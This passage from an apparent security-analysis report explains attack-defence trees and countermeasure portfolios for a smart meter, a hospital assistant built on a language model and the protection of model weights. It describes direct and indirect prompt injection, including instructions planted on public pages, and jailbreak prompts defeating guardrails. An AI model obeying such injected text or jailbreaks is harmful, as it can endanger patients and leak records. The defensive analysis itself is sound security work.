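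### The worst an attacker with a given budget can do

The meter study includes the attacker's costs but not the provider's losses. These losses are awkward to include because an extra attack step can increase them, and the shortcut for shared steps then fails. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) presents a separate method for finding the most damage an attacker with budget $U$ can do.

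Each attack step has a cost, and every node, including the intermediate ones, has a damage value. The damage from an attack is the sum over all the nodes it reaches. If $\hat{c}(A)$ is the total cost of attack $A$ and $\hat{d}(A)$ its total damage, the answer is

$$\max_{A:\,\hat{c}(A)\le U}\ \hat{d}(A)$$

In the example, an attacker can stop a factory's production either with a cyberattack that costs 1 or by destroying a robot, which requires forcing a door at a cost of 2 and placing a bomb at a cost of 3. Stopping production does 200 of damage (in thousands of dollars). Forcing the door adds 10, and destroying the robot adds 100.

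| Attacker's budget | Worst attack | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | none | 0 |
| 1 to below 3 | cyberattack | 200 |
| 3 to below 5 | cyberattack and forced door | 210 |
| 5 or more | forced door and bomb | 310 |

Suppose the factory blocks the cyberattack completely. The cheapest way to stop production now costs 5 instead of 1. The worst damage an attacker with a budget of 4 can do falls from 210 to 10, but an attacker with a budget of 5 can still do 310 of damage, as before.

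The damage to the forced door counts even if the attacker gets no further. Most methods include only attacks that reach the root of the tree, but a failed attempt to rob a cash machine with explosives still wrecks the machine.

The usual way of discarding dominated options fails here. Placing a bomb costs 3 and does no damage by itself, so at that leaf it looks worse than doing nothing. An algorithm that discarded it would never find the most damaging attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga solve this by also recording whether the attack reaches the node. They keep an option that reaches the node even if a cheaper option does as much damage without reaching it. For trees with shared steps, they use integer programming. They prove that this problem is NP-hard too, and they leave open the case of trees with both shared steps and steps that may fail.

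### Matching attacks with countermeasures

A defender with a fixed budget has to choose which countermeasures in the tree to buy. In *How well can I secure my system?* (2017), Kordy and Wideł first extract a list of attacks together with the countermeasures that stop each one, then use integer programming to choose among the countermeasures. This version assumed that no step appears twice. Wideł removed this restriction in *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees* (2019), and Fila and Wideł published a version of the framework in 2020.

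They call the list the tree's defence semantics. Each entry pairs an attack that contains no unnecessary steps with a smallest set of countermeasures that stops it. For the bank tree, Wideł's list amounts to this:

- Watching the customer type the PIN: stopped by covering the keypad.
- Phishing: stopped by SMS authentication.
- Guessing the user name and password: stopped by a strong password or by SMS authentication.
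- Guessing both and stealing the phone: stopped by a strong password.

Three attacks are missing because nothing in the tree stops them, among them phishing combined with stealing the phone.

The second stage has a yes/no variable $x_k$ for each countermeasure, equal to 1 if the defender buys it. Another variable, $z_i$, is 1 if attack $i$ is still open. A third, $f_j$, is 1 if the defender lacks at least one member of the stopping set $D_j$. With prices $c_k$ and $p$ countermeasures in total, the main constraints are

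$$\sum_k c_k x_k \le B$$

$$f_j \ge \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k\in D_j}(1-x_k), \qquad z_i \ge 1-\sum_{j\,\text{stops}\,i}(1-f_j)$$

The first keeps spending within the budget $B$. The second sets $f_j$ to 1 if any member of the set is missing. The third keeps an attack open unless the defender has bought at least one complete set that stops it. (The full program has two more groups of constraints, which prevent $f_j$ and $z_i$ from being 1 when they should be 0.)

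Because the constraints refer to whole sets, the solver can find countermeasures that are useful only together. In an example by Kordy and Wideł, Bob has 50 minutes to learn how to protect his computer password. Learning to encrypt his disk with a password takes 20 minutes and security training takes 25. Encryption alone fails if someone watches him type, and the training alone protects nothing. Together they take 45 minutes and stop all four attacks on the list. The list omits a fifth attack, guessing the password, because no countermeasure in the tree stops it, so "all attacks stopped" means all the attacks that the defender could have stopped.

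### Different objectives

The constraints determine what the defender can afford but not what counts as a good result. The two works give several objectives:

- Coverage minimises the number of open attacks, $\sum_i z_i$.
- Impact minimises the largest loss that any open attack would cause.
- Attacker's investment maximises the cost of the cheapest open attack.
- Attractiveness, a generalisation by Wideł, replaces the attacker's cost with any score. One version blocks the attacks that rank best on several attributes first.
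- Full protection drops the budget and finds the cheapest portfolio that stops every attack on the list.

The third needs care because the program, as Wideł writes it, compares only the attacks on the list. In the bank tree, if the defender covers the keypad and uses SMS authentication, the only listed attack left open is to guess both credentials and steal the phone, for 310. But the thief can also phish and steal the phone for 140, as the front in the previous section showed, and the list omits this attack because the defender cannot stop it. The analyst should therefore find the cheapest unstoppable attack separately and report the smaller of the two figures. The meter tree does not have this problem because the provider can stop all 33 attacks.

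### What the analysis recommended for the meter

Fila and Wideł built these methods into a free tool called OSEAD (Optimal Strategies Extractor for Attack–Defense trees). The user loads a tree, enters the values and chooses a task, such as finding the best attacks or the best set of countermeasures. They ran it on the meter tree with two objectives, coverage and attacker's investment. The table gives the main portfolios, with their total prices and the success probabilities calculated from Fila and Wideł's estimates.

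| Portfolio | Price in euros | Open attacks | Cheapest open attack, in euros | Best chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 33 | 0 | 64% |
| Authentication for changes, vetting | 13,920 | 4 | 0 | 41% |
| Limits online and on documents, vetting | 19,520 | 8 | 14 | 64% |
| Authentication for changes, limits online, vetting | 23,520 | 2 | 0 | 10% |
| All four of these countermeasures | 33,120 | 0 | none | none |

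A provider with 20,000 euros should buy the second portfolio if it wants coverage and the third if it wants to make the attack expensive. The third looks like a poor choice, though, because it costs 19,520 euros and raises the student's cost by only 14 euros, the price of making a probe. His most reliable attack is as likely to succeed as before, and if he can borrow a probe, his cost does not rise at all.

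With 30,000 euros, the coverage objective selects the fourth portfolio. For attacker's investment, OSEAD returned the third portfolio plus warnings to staff about common tricks. The warnings add 1,500 euros, but the student's minimum cost stays at 14 euros. They stop nothing in this tree that the other three countermeasures don't already stop, because the student can no longer find out which technician to approach. The solver could still include them because its objective ignored unspent money. A second run that looks for the cheapest portfolio with the same result would leave them out.

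The coverage figures also count variants of the same attack separately. The student has two ways to get a probe, and for each the tree has 13 attacks, one without a password and 12 that differ in how he obtains one. Together these make up 26 of the 33 attacks. But he needs a password only if the provider has bought the connection password, which none of the recommended portfolios includes. Under those portfolios, the 24 attacks that use a password are the same as the two that don't, with unnecessary steps added.

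Without them, nine attacks remain. Authentication and vetting stop five of the nine, while the limits and vetting stop seven. The ranking of the two portfolios at 20,000 euros therefore reverses, although nothing about the student or the meter has changed. Counting attacks favours countermeasures that block whichever part of the tree the analyst described in most detail.

The portfolio for 33,120 euros avoids all these disputes, and a provider with 30,000 euros is only 3,120 short of it. It is unclear from the analysis whether the portfolio is worth the price. Fila and Wideł leave out the student's savings on his bills and his risk of arrest, and their tree covers one meter, whereas a provider would worry mainly about large-scale tampering.

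### How long the search takes

OSEAD solved each problem in the meter study within a second, but the number of nodes is a poor guide to running time. In tests of the 2017 prototype, Kordy and Wideł solved one random tree with 500 nodes in less than a second, while the solver needed more than an hour for a tree with 100 nodes. For one tree with 80 nodes, listing the attacks alone took more than three hours.

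Wideł identifies the list of attacks and countermeasures as the bottleneck. *Fast and Optimal Countermeasure Selection for Attack Defence Trees* (Muller, Harpes and Muller, 2017) searches the combinations of countermeasures using branch and bound. The algorithm decides on one countermeasure at a time and calculates the best result the remaining choices could still achieve. If this is worse than a portfolio it has already found, it skips every combination that includes the choices made so far. The answer is still exact, and the search is much faster than trying every combination, though in the worst case it may skip very few. Integer-programming solvers commonly use the same principle, so any advantage over Wideł's approach would come mainly from not building the list first.

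### Three countermeasures and a budget of 10

A small example isolates the choice of objective. A defender has a budget of 10. Countermeasure A costs 6 and stops a loss of 9. Countermeasures B and C cost 5 each, and each stops a separate loss of 7.

A common shortcut is to buy whatever gives the most value per unit of cost. A gives 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5, while B and C give 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 each. The defender buys A and has 4 left, which is not enough for anything else.

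| Purchase | Price | Total loss prevented | Largest loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| B and C | 10 | 14 | 9 |

A defender who wants to prevent the greatest total loss should buy B and C. One who wants to minimise the largest remaining loss should buy A. The shortcut also leads to A, but only by coincidence, because it doesn't take the remaining losses into account.

Now suppose B and C stop the same loss of 7. Buying both prevents 7 and leaves 9, while A prevents 9 and leaves 7. A is better on both objectives. The prices and separate values of the three countermeasures haven't changed, so a defender with only those figures couldn't tell the two situations apart.

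A slightly larger budget can also remove the need to choose between the two objectives, so it is worth checking for this before debating them. If B and C stop separate losses, a defender with a budget of 11 instead of 10 can buy A and B, which prevents 16 and leaves 7. This is at least as good as either earlier purchase on both objectives.

### Countermeasures that may fail

So far, we have assumed that every countermeasure works perfectly. In the stochastic version of the program, Wideł gives each one a random variable $\xi_k$, which is 1 if the countermeasure works and 0 if it fails. The constraints use $\xi_k x_k$ in place of $x_k$, so a countermeasure helps only if the defender has bought it and it works. The defender chooses the portfolio with the best expected result. Since the number of combinations of successes and failures grows quickly with the number of countermeasures, one way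 to solve the problem is to draw a random sample of combinations and find the portfolio that does best on average across the sample.

If A always works but B and C each work 60% of the time, B and C together prevent an expected loss of 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. A prevents 9, so buying A now also reduces total loss more than buying B and C.

A backup can also be worth buying when countermeasures are unreliable. If B and C stop the same loss of 7, buying one prevents an expected loss of 4.2. Buying both prevents 0.84 × 7 = 5.88 if they fail independently, so the second adds 1.68. It added nothing when both were certain to work. If they always fail together, perhaps because both depend on the same software, the second also adds nothing. The defender therefore needs to know how likely the countermeasures are to fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

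The model also assumes that a countermeasure either works against every attack it covers or fails against all of them. This suits a policy that staff may or may not follow, but it suits a language model's input filter less well, because an attacker can rewrite a text that is caught and try again.

### What each objective assumes about the attacker

Adding up the prevented losses makes sense if all the attacks will happen, or if each is equally likely. This is reasonable for a provider with thousands of customers, some of whom will try each method regardless of what the provider has blocked. If some attacks are more common, the defender can weight the losses by frequency. Using coverage means assuming that every attack on the list is equally likely and equally harmful, which is hard to believe given the 24 padded attacks on the meter.

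Minimising the largest remaining loss assumes a single attacker who knows which attacks are still possible, can afford any of them and wants to do as much damage as possible. If the attacker has a limited budget $U$, the defender should consider only the attacks that cost at most $U$, as in the factory. Maximising the attacker's investment assumes an attacker who wants to reach the root as cheaply as possible and gives up when the price is too high. The student doesn't fit this description well, because he would probably pay 71 euros for a probe that more than doubles his chance of success.

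A defender who doesn't know which attacker to expect can assign a probability to each. Suppose that in the example with three separate losses, the attacker finds the worst open attack with probability $q$, and otherwise picks one of the three at random without checking whether it is blocked. Buying A leaves an expected loss of $7q + \tfrac{14}{3}(1-q)$, and buying B and C leaves $9q + 3(1-q)$. These are equal at $q = 5/11$, so A is the better purchase if the defender thinks the attacker is more than about 45% likely to study the defences first.

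## A hospital assistant built on a language model: comparing portfolios of countermeasures

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, apply attack-defence trees to a hospital assistant built on a language model, which the bank and electricity provider examples did not include. They compare portfolios of countermeasures by how much harder each makes an attack.

The assistant is a representative design, not a product in use at a particular hospital. Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. Software called an orchestrator plans the steps, fetches patient records from the hospital's platform and calls outside services such as translators and clinical knowledge bases. It then assembles a prompt for the language model, which writes the answer. Text can reach the model from the user, the records, the outside services and the orchestrator's memory.

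Nagaraja and Bahsi draw a separate tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and blocking access to the records when people need them. The first tree has five branches under an OR root: prompt injection, mishandled sessions, orchestration errors, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic. The method is for use early in a project, before anyone knows which software versions the hospital will run or what flaws they will have.

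### Preconditions and execution

An ordered-AND gate connects the two parts of each path. The preconditions are what the attacker needs before the attack can begin, and the execution is the attack itself. This separates countermeasures that make the preconditions harder to meet, such as stronger logins, from those that make the attack harder to carry out, such as checks on prompts.

For prompt injection, the tree lists five preconditions, any one of which is enough:

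- hijack a user's account
- take over a user's computer
- be an authorised user with bad intentions
- steal an API key, a credential that lets software send prompts directly
- intercept the traffic between the user and the web application

The attacker can then inject the prompt directly, or indirectly through a translator, knowledge base or other tool.

### Scoring a path

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi take the part of it that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit:

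$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The four factors have fixed weights in version 3.1 of the standard, for attacks that stay within one system:

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV), where the attacker has to be | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
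| User interaction (UI), whether someone else has to act | none 0.85, required 0.62 |

A remote attack with low complexity that needs no privileges and no help from a user scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89, the highest possible score. Lower scores mean harder attacks.

To choose the values for an attack step, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a similar flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and reuse its ratings. If several flaws fit, they use the ratings of the one that is easiest to exploit. If none fits well, they adapt the ratings of a flaw that resembles the step. Taking over a computer scores 3.89. Hijacking an account and being a malicious user both score 2.84, because they need an ordinary user's privileges. Interception scores 2.22 and stealing an API key scores 2.07.

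The ratings are an improvement on the invented costs in the bank tree because other people can look them up and dispute them. But each rating describes one flaw in one piece of software. The malicious user's 2.84 comes from such a flaw, so the hospital can't use it to estimate how many of its staff would misuse their access.

An OR node takes the highest score among its children, because the attacker picks the easiest option. AND and ordered-AND nodes take the lowest, because a path is assumed to be as hard as its hardest step. Counting a shared step twice therefore doesn't change the score, as with the skill attribute. The drawback is that a path with five equally hard steps scores the same as a path with just one of them.

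Nagaraja and Bahsi make one exception. They argue that the way an attacker gets in affects how hard the next step is, because some footholds are stable and others depend on rare timing. They therefore replace the execution step's own complexity with the one that most of the preconditions have, and count a tie as high complexity. If $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the preconditions and $V^{*}$ is the execution step with this majority complexity, the path scores

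$$E_{\text{path}} = \min\big(\max_i E(p_i),\; E(V^{*})\big)$$

Four of the five preconditions for prompt injection have low complexity, so the execution step does too and scores 3.89. The easiest precondition has the same score, which makes it the baseline for the whole path.

Harm is added to the score only at the root of the tree. For interference with medical procedures, Nagaraja and Bahsi assume a high impact on the integrity of the assistant's advice and none on confidentiality or availability, which adds 3.60. The total is 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

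### Four portfolios against prompt injection

A countermeasure changes one or more of the four factors. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, raises the privileges required to hijack an account from low to high, which lowers that step's score from 2.84 to 1.23. Requiring a person to approve high-impact actions changes the user interaction factor from none to required.

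Each countermeasure also has a cost level from 1 to 4, which reflects engineering effort, new infrastructure, operational burden and disruption to users. Level 1 is a configuration change that one engineer can make and users don't notice. Level 4 is an organisation-wide programme that changes how people work. Human approval is level 4 because of the staff it needs.

Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four scenarios with the baseline:

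| Portfolio | Easiest precondition | Execution | Path | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | none |
| One precondition: tie sessions to approved devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 3 |
| All five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 2–3 |
| Execution guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1–3 |
| All five preconditions and human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2–4 |

The first portfolio makes it harder to take over a user's computer, so the attacker switches to hijacking an account or being a malicious user, with an execution score of 2.84. The second adds multi-factor authentication, short-lived session tokens, tighter staff permissions, more limited API keys and better protection of web traffic. It has no guardrails, but the execution score still falls to 2.22 because three of the five preconditions now have high complexity. The third portfolio's guardrails put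 prompts into a standard form, keep instructions and data in separate fields, and restrict text that tries to override the assistant's instructions.

Human approval lowers the execution score in the last portfolio from 2.22 to 1.62, but the path's score stays the same because the preconditions already limit it to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it shows where the hospital would pay twice for the same protection. They still recommend approval as a last resort for high-impact clinical actions.

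The claim that the hospital would be paying twice depends on the rule that a path is as hard as its hardest step. Suppose an attacker meets a precondition one time in ten and the injection then works half the time, so the attack succeeds 5% of the time. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions reduces this to 2.5%. This reduction appears when the probabilities are multiplied, but may not appear under the hardest-step rule, which uses only the lowest one. Halving the risk of a wrong drug dose could well justify the cost of the staff.

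### Costs that don't add up to a budget

The cost levels are only a ranking. A level-4 countermeasure costs more than a level-2 one, but not necessarily twice as much, so the hospital can't add up the levels and check the total against a budget. It also can't calculate the reduction in exploitability per unit of cost, which is the subject of one of the study's research questions.

Reporting a portfolio's cost as a range of levels hides its total cost. Protecting one precondition has cost level 3, while protecting all five has levels 2–3 and so looks no more expensive. But the larger portfolio contains the same device check plus five other countermeasures. If a hospital priced level 2 at 20,000 euros and level 3 at 60,000 (invented figures), the smaller portfolio would cost 60,000 euros and the larger one 200,000. Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest converting the levels into local budgets or staffing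 estimates, which a hospital with a fixed budget would have to do before it could use the comparison.

### Cheaper portfolios that the four scenarios miss

Nagaraja and Bahsi chose four fixed scenarios to avoid searching an exponential number of combinations, but the search would have been small. Thirteen of their countermeasures change the score of the prompt-injection path, which makes 8,192 possible portfolios, and a computer can score them all almost instantly.

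Such a search would have improved on every one of the four, even by the study's own scores:

- *One precondition.* Software that detects malware on users' computers, together with a hardened operating system, is at level 2. It lowers the takeover score to 2.22, below the 2.84 of the next easiest precondition. The path therefore scores 2.84, the same as with the level-3 device check.
- *All five preconditions.* Short-lived tokens alone bring account hijacking down to 1.62. Two other preconditions are also at 1.62, so multi-factor authentication doesn't lower the path's score any further.
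- *Execution guardrails.* Putting prompts into a standard form raises the complexity to high by itself. Complexity has only two values, so the other two guardrails add nothing.
- *All five preconditions and human approval.* The path scores the same without human approval.

The last three comparisons need no prices, because in each case the smaller portfolio is part of the larger one.

The search would also have found a different kind of portfolio, which combines standard-form prompts with human approval. It brings the execution step to 1.62 without changing any of the five preconditions. The path then scores 1.62, the same as the two best scenarios in the study.

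A hospital should not abandon multi-factor authentication because of this arithmetic. It looks superfluous only because the attacker must also meet two other preconditions of equal difficulty, and those difficulty estimates are rough. Optimising such coarse scores would often mean removing a sensible second layer of defence. Still, a defender should know which countermeasures in a recommended portfolio produced its score.

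### The other branches of the tree

The scores above are for one branch. The root is an OR node, so its score is the highest among the five branches:

| Branch | Exploitability | Score with impact |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Mishandled sessions | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Orchestration errors | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Tampering with the model | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Interception of web traffic | 2.22 | 5.9 |

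If the hospital lowers prompt injection to 1.62, the root stays at 3.89 because an attacker can still interfere with medical procedures through any of the next three branches. The email owner who bought the login key but left the assistant unprotected had the same problem.

Nagaraja and Bahsi also work through orchestration errors. Execution countermeasures alone lower that path's score from 3.89 to 1.62. Hardened preconditions alone do the same, and combining the two again gives no further reduction. The execution countermeasures include a list of permitted tasks, checks that tasks run in the right order, and signatures on answers from other software. But a hospital that bought the best portfolio for both branches would still have a root score of 3.89, because of the sessions and the model.

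Some countermeasures would help on several branches. Weak authentication is a precondition for both mishandled sessions and orchestration errors, and is represented by the same catalogued flaw in each. Missing integrity checks appear under both orchestration errors and model tampering. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite such shared weak points as a reason to draw trees. But their portfolios treat one branch at a time, so a countermeasure that protects three branches gets no more credit than one that protects a single branch. Scoring each portfolio at the root, as the methods from the bank and meter trees do, would correct this.

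### Why so many attacks score 7.5

Across the three trees, 13 of the 15 branches score 7.5, so the scores are of little use to a hospital deciding where to start.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) had already criticised CVSS for this kind of uniformity in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They used three language models to rate 56 published attacks on language models, checked the reasoning themselves and averaged the results. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. Privileges and user interaction were usually "none", and only attack complexity varied much. They concluded that CVSS can't distinguish such attacks well enough to rank them, and suggested that future scoring systems take account of how often an attack succeeds.

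Part of this uniformity may come from the models that did the rating. Mansour Bahar and Wazan report that the models sometimes repeated the same values for different attacks, and that one of them changed its answers when asked for distinct evaluations. Some final scores did differ, with those for the eight prompt-injection attacks ranging from 5.9 to 9.3. If nearly every attack on an online model comes over the network, giving them all the same value for that factor is accurate, though it doesn't help rank them.

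Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that whole paths may differ even when single attacks have similar scores. When their paths also had similar scores, they explained that they had deliberately chosen attacks that work over a network, given each goal a single high impact value, and assumed that no countermeasures were in place yet. In their view, the fall in a score after a countermeasure matters more than the score itself, and the tree shows how two paths with the same score differ. For example, prompt injection depends on users' computers and weak prompt checks, while orchestration errors depend on whether the orchestrator verifies its tasks and memory.

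That is a fair account of what the trees are good for, but an engineer could find the weak points in a tree without numbers. The scoring rules also tend to make scores similar. An OR node takes the highest score among its children, so one easy precondition is enough to give the whole family the maximum score of 3.89. This becomes more likely as the analyst lists more preconditions. All seven branches of the availability tree share a family that contains two such preconditions, so only the execution step can give them different scores.

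Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 has no natural way to represent some attacks on language models, such as floods of prompts that need a lot of computation, or software agents that call each other in endless loops. They propose trying version 4.0, which has more detailed factors.

The two pairs of researchers differ more over the exploitability of indirect prompt injection than most of the portfolios differ from each other. Mansour Bahar and Wazan rate the attack as highly complex and dependent on a user's action, which gives an exploitability of 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi give it 3.89 with no countermeasures and reach 1.62 only with their best portfolios.

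### A precondition that the tree leaves out

All five preconditions for prompt injection give the attacker control of what a user, or software with a user's credentials, sends to the assistant. Indirect injection doesn't need this control, because an outsider can write instructions on a public page that the assistant later reads, without hijacking an account or intercepting traffic. Nagaraja and Bahsi place indirect injection in the execution part of the path, so in their tree even this outsider must first meet one of the five preconditions.

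Their companion paper, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), comes closer. It scores risks more simply, by multiplying likelihood and impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. It gives the precondition for indirect injection as using outside resources without sanitising them. This precondition is not among the five that Nagaraja and Bahsi scored for the portfolios.

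Suppose the analyst adds it. Planting text on a public page needs no privileges or special conditions, so it scores 3.89. The baseline stays the same because the path already scored 3.89, but the portfolio scores change. The fourth column below uses a different rule for the execution step, explained after the table.

| Portfolio | Published score | With planted text, majority complexity | With planted text, each precondition's own complexity |
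|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| One precondition | 2.84 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| All five original preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 3.89 |
| Execution guardrails only | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| All five and human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 2.84 |

With all five original preconditions hardened, three have high complexity (hijacked account, hijacked computer, interception) and two have low complexity (malicious user, stolen key). The planted text adds a third with low complexity, which creates a tie. The tie counts as high complexity, so the execution step and the path both score 2.22.

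But the countermeasures don't hinder the outsider who planted the text. Short-lived session tokens and better-protected web traffic have no effect on a public page. If the execution step instead has the complexity of the precondition that the attacker actually used, it scores 3.89. That returns the path's score to the baseline, so the hospital has bought six countermeasures without making this attack any harder.

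The corrected rule scores each precondition together with its own version of the execution step, $V_i$, and then takes the easiest combination:

$$E_{\text{path}} = \max_i\, \min\big(E(p_i),\, E(V_i)\big)$$

For the five original preconditions, this gives exactly the published score in every scenario, so a reader could not have noticed the problem with the majority rule from the published results.

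The ranking also changes. Hardening all the preconditions beats guardrails alone in the published column, but guardrails alone are the best of the four in the last column. Human approval is no longer redundant there, because it lowers the score from 3.89 to 2.84. Guardrails combined with human approval, the portfolio missing from the study, score 1.62 in all three columns.

These results depend on the score of 3.89 for planting the text. If the analyst decides that a user has to ask a question that leads the assistant to the page, the score is 2.84. Fully hardening the original preconditions then gives 2.22 under the majority rule and 2.84 under the corrected rule. With Mansour Bahar and Wazan's less alarming ratings, which include high complexity and give a score of 1.62, the extra precondition changes nothing under the corrected rule. Under the majority rule, it creates a tie in the one-precondition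 portfolio and lowers that portfolio's score from 2.84 to 2.22, even though the attacker has gained an option. The choice of portfolio therefore depends on how easy indirect injection is, which the hospital could test on its own assistant.

### Why the majority rule fails

Nagaraja and Bahsi count a tie as high complexity, which lowers the CVSS score and makes the system look safer. They call this rule conservative, but a cautious rule would count a tie as low complexity.

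Nagaraja and Bahsi's own illustration has two low-complexity preconditions, followed by an injection step that scores 2.84. The defender hardens the first precondition, which creates a tie, and the injection step's score falls to 1.62. The attacker can still use the second precondition as before. They interpret the lower score to mean that a harder foothold leaves the attacker with less room to act. That would be true if the attacker had to use the hardened precondition, but their rule for OR nodes assumes that the attacker picks the easiest one.

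A majority also depends on how the analyst words the list. In the example above, hardening the original preconditions gave a score of 2.22 with the planted text added. If the analyst splits the planted text into "a public web page" and "an article in a knowledge base", low complexity has a majority of four to three and the path scores 3.89, even though the assistant and its countermeasures are the same. Coverage in the meter study had a similar weakness.

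Finding new attacks can even lower the score. The original baseline has four preconditions of low complexity and one of high complexity. If three more of high complexity are added, the vote is tied and the execution step's score drops to 2.22, as does the path's. An extra option can never make an attacker worse off, so any rule that lowers the score when options are added needs replacing.

### Assumed effects and uncounted countermeasures

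The guardrails lower the score from 3.89 to 2.22 because Nagaraja and Bahsi judged that guardrails raise attack complexity from low to high. They did not test the guardrails on a model. The change in complexity multiplies the score by 0.44 ÷ 0.77, a 43% reduction, regardless of how many malicious prompts a guardrail stops.

Real guardrails can be weak. Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, tested a model called Mistral Small 3.1 with jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model break its own rules. Of the applicable prompts, 78% produced harmful output without the official safety measure and 70% did with it. The test covered only one model and used a different guardrail from the hospital's. Its prompts came from a fixed public collection, whereas an adaptive attacker could design prompts to get past the safety measure. A hospital could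 replace the assumed value with an attack success rate from tests of its own assistant, much as Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest.

Monitoring has the opposite problem, because it can never improve the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude alerts, logs and audits because these don't make a single successful attack any harder. They describe these measures as complementary and accept that a faster response reduces harm. But a hospital that ranks portfolios by this score will never choose monitoring, even if an alert would let a pharmacist stop a dangerous prescription in time. The impact at the root is fixed, so the benefit can't be recorded there either. Roy, Kim and Trivedi's trees, which model detection and mitigation as separate events, would let the hospital include it.

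The boundary between the two groups is also hard to defend. Nagaraja and Bahsi give credit for short-lived session tokens because they limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. They give no credit for replacing API keys often, although this also limits how long a stolen credential works. Crediting the session tokens helps to produce a majority for high complexity, which affects the score for the whole path.

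### Other trees for AI systems

Attack trees for machine learning predate this study. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) derived them from a map of the points where an attacker could reach a machine-learning system, for choosing defences during design and checking the finished system. *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) added a method for estimating the risk at each node. It covers attacks on the confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy of such systems, and aims to assess risks, the step before choosing a portfolio.

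More recent work automates drawing the trees. Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest that language models could propose preconditions an analyst has missed, as long as a person checks them. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system along these lines for cloud software. Several language-model agents read the code, draft attack trees and propose countermeasures, and people review the work at three points. The system also matches each attack step to a catalogue of known techniques, and this matching was the main limit on its accuracy. A tree drafted this way might well have included the planting of text in a knowledge base, since that attack is already well known.

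## Theft of model weights: from a list of attack routes to a ranking of countermeasures

The hospital was defending what a model does, but the company that trained the model also has to protect the model itself from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than anything else the company owns. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can avoid the cost of training, run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words), and ignore the developer's restrictions.

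### RAND's routes, attackers and levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and searched the public record of past attacks to compile a list of 38 attack routes in nine categories. It included a route if it found a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that never became public.

The report sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level against each class.

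| Class | Who is in it | Security level that should stop them |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | standard operations by leading state hackers | SL4 |
| OC5 | the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

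Each class can do everything the class below it can, and each level contains all the measures of the levels below it.

For each attack route and class of attacker, RAND asked experts to score the likelihood that one operation would succeed, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The assumed victim was an average technology company with SL1 security. RAND then assigned the countermeasures for each route to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight routes scored 1 for the first three classes and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals and its own staff can ignore them.

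A defender can rely on the scores in the lower half of the scale, but those in the upper half are a compromise between experts who disagree about basics. The experts broadly agreed about OC1 to OC3 but much less about states. Their opinions on how to reach SL4 and SL5 ranged from "SL3 is enough against everybody" to "no system could seriously hold up an OC5 operation".

### Later standards, developers' measures and reported cases

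In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Version 0.1 of the draft concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo proposes a national programme with the same aim in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

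The security measures that developers have described publicly are more modest. In May 2025 Anthropic reported more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. These controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to OC3. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes cutting the company's training clusters off from the internet to contain the models, which should also hinder a thief.

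Few leaks of model weights are known. RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is better documented. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

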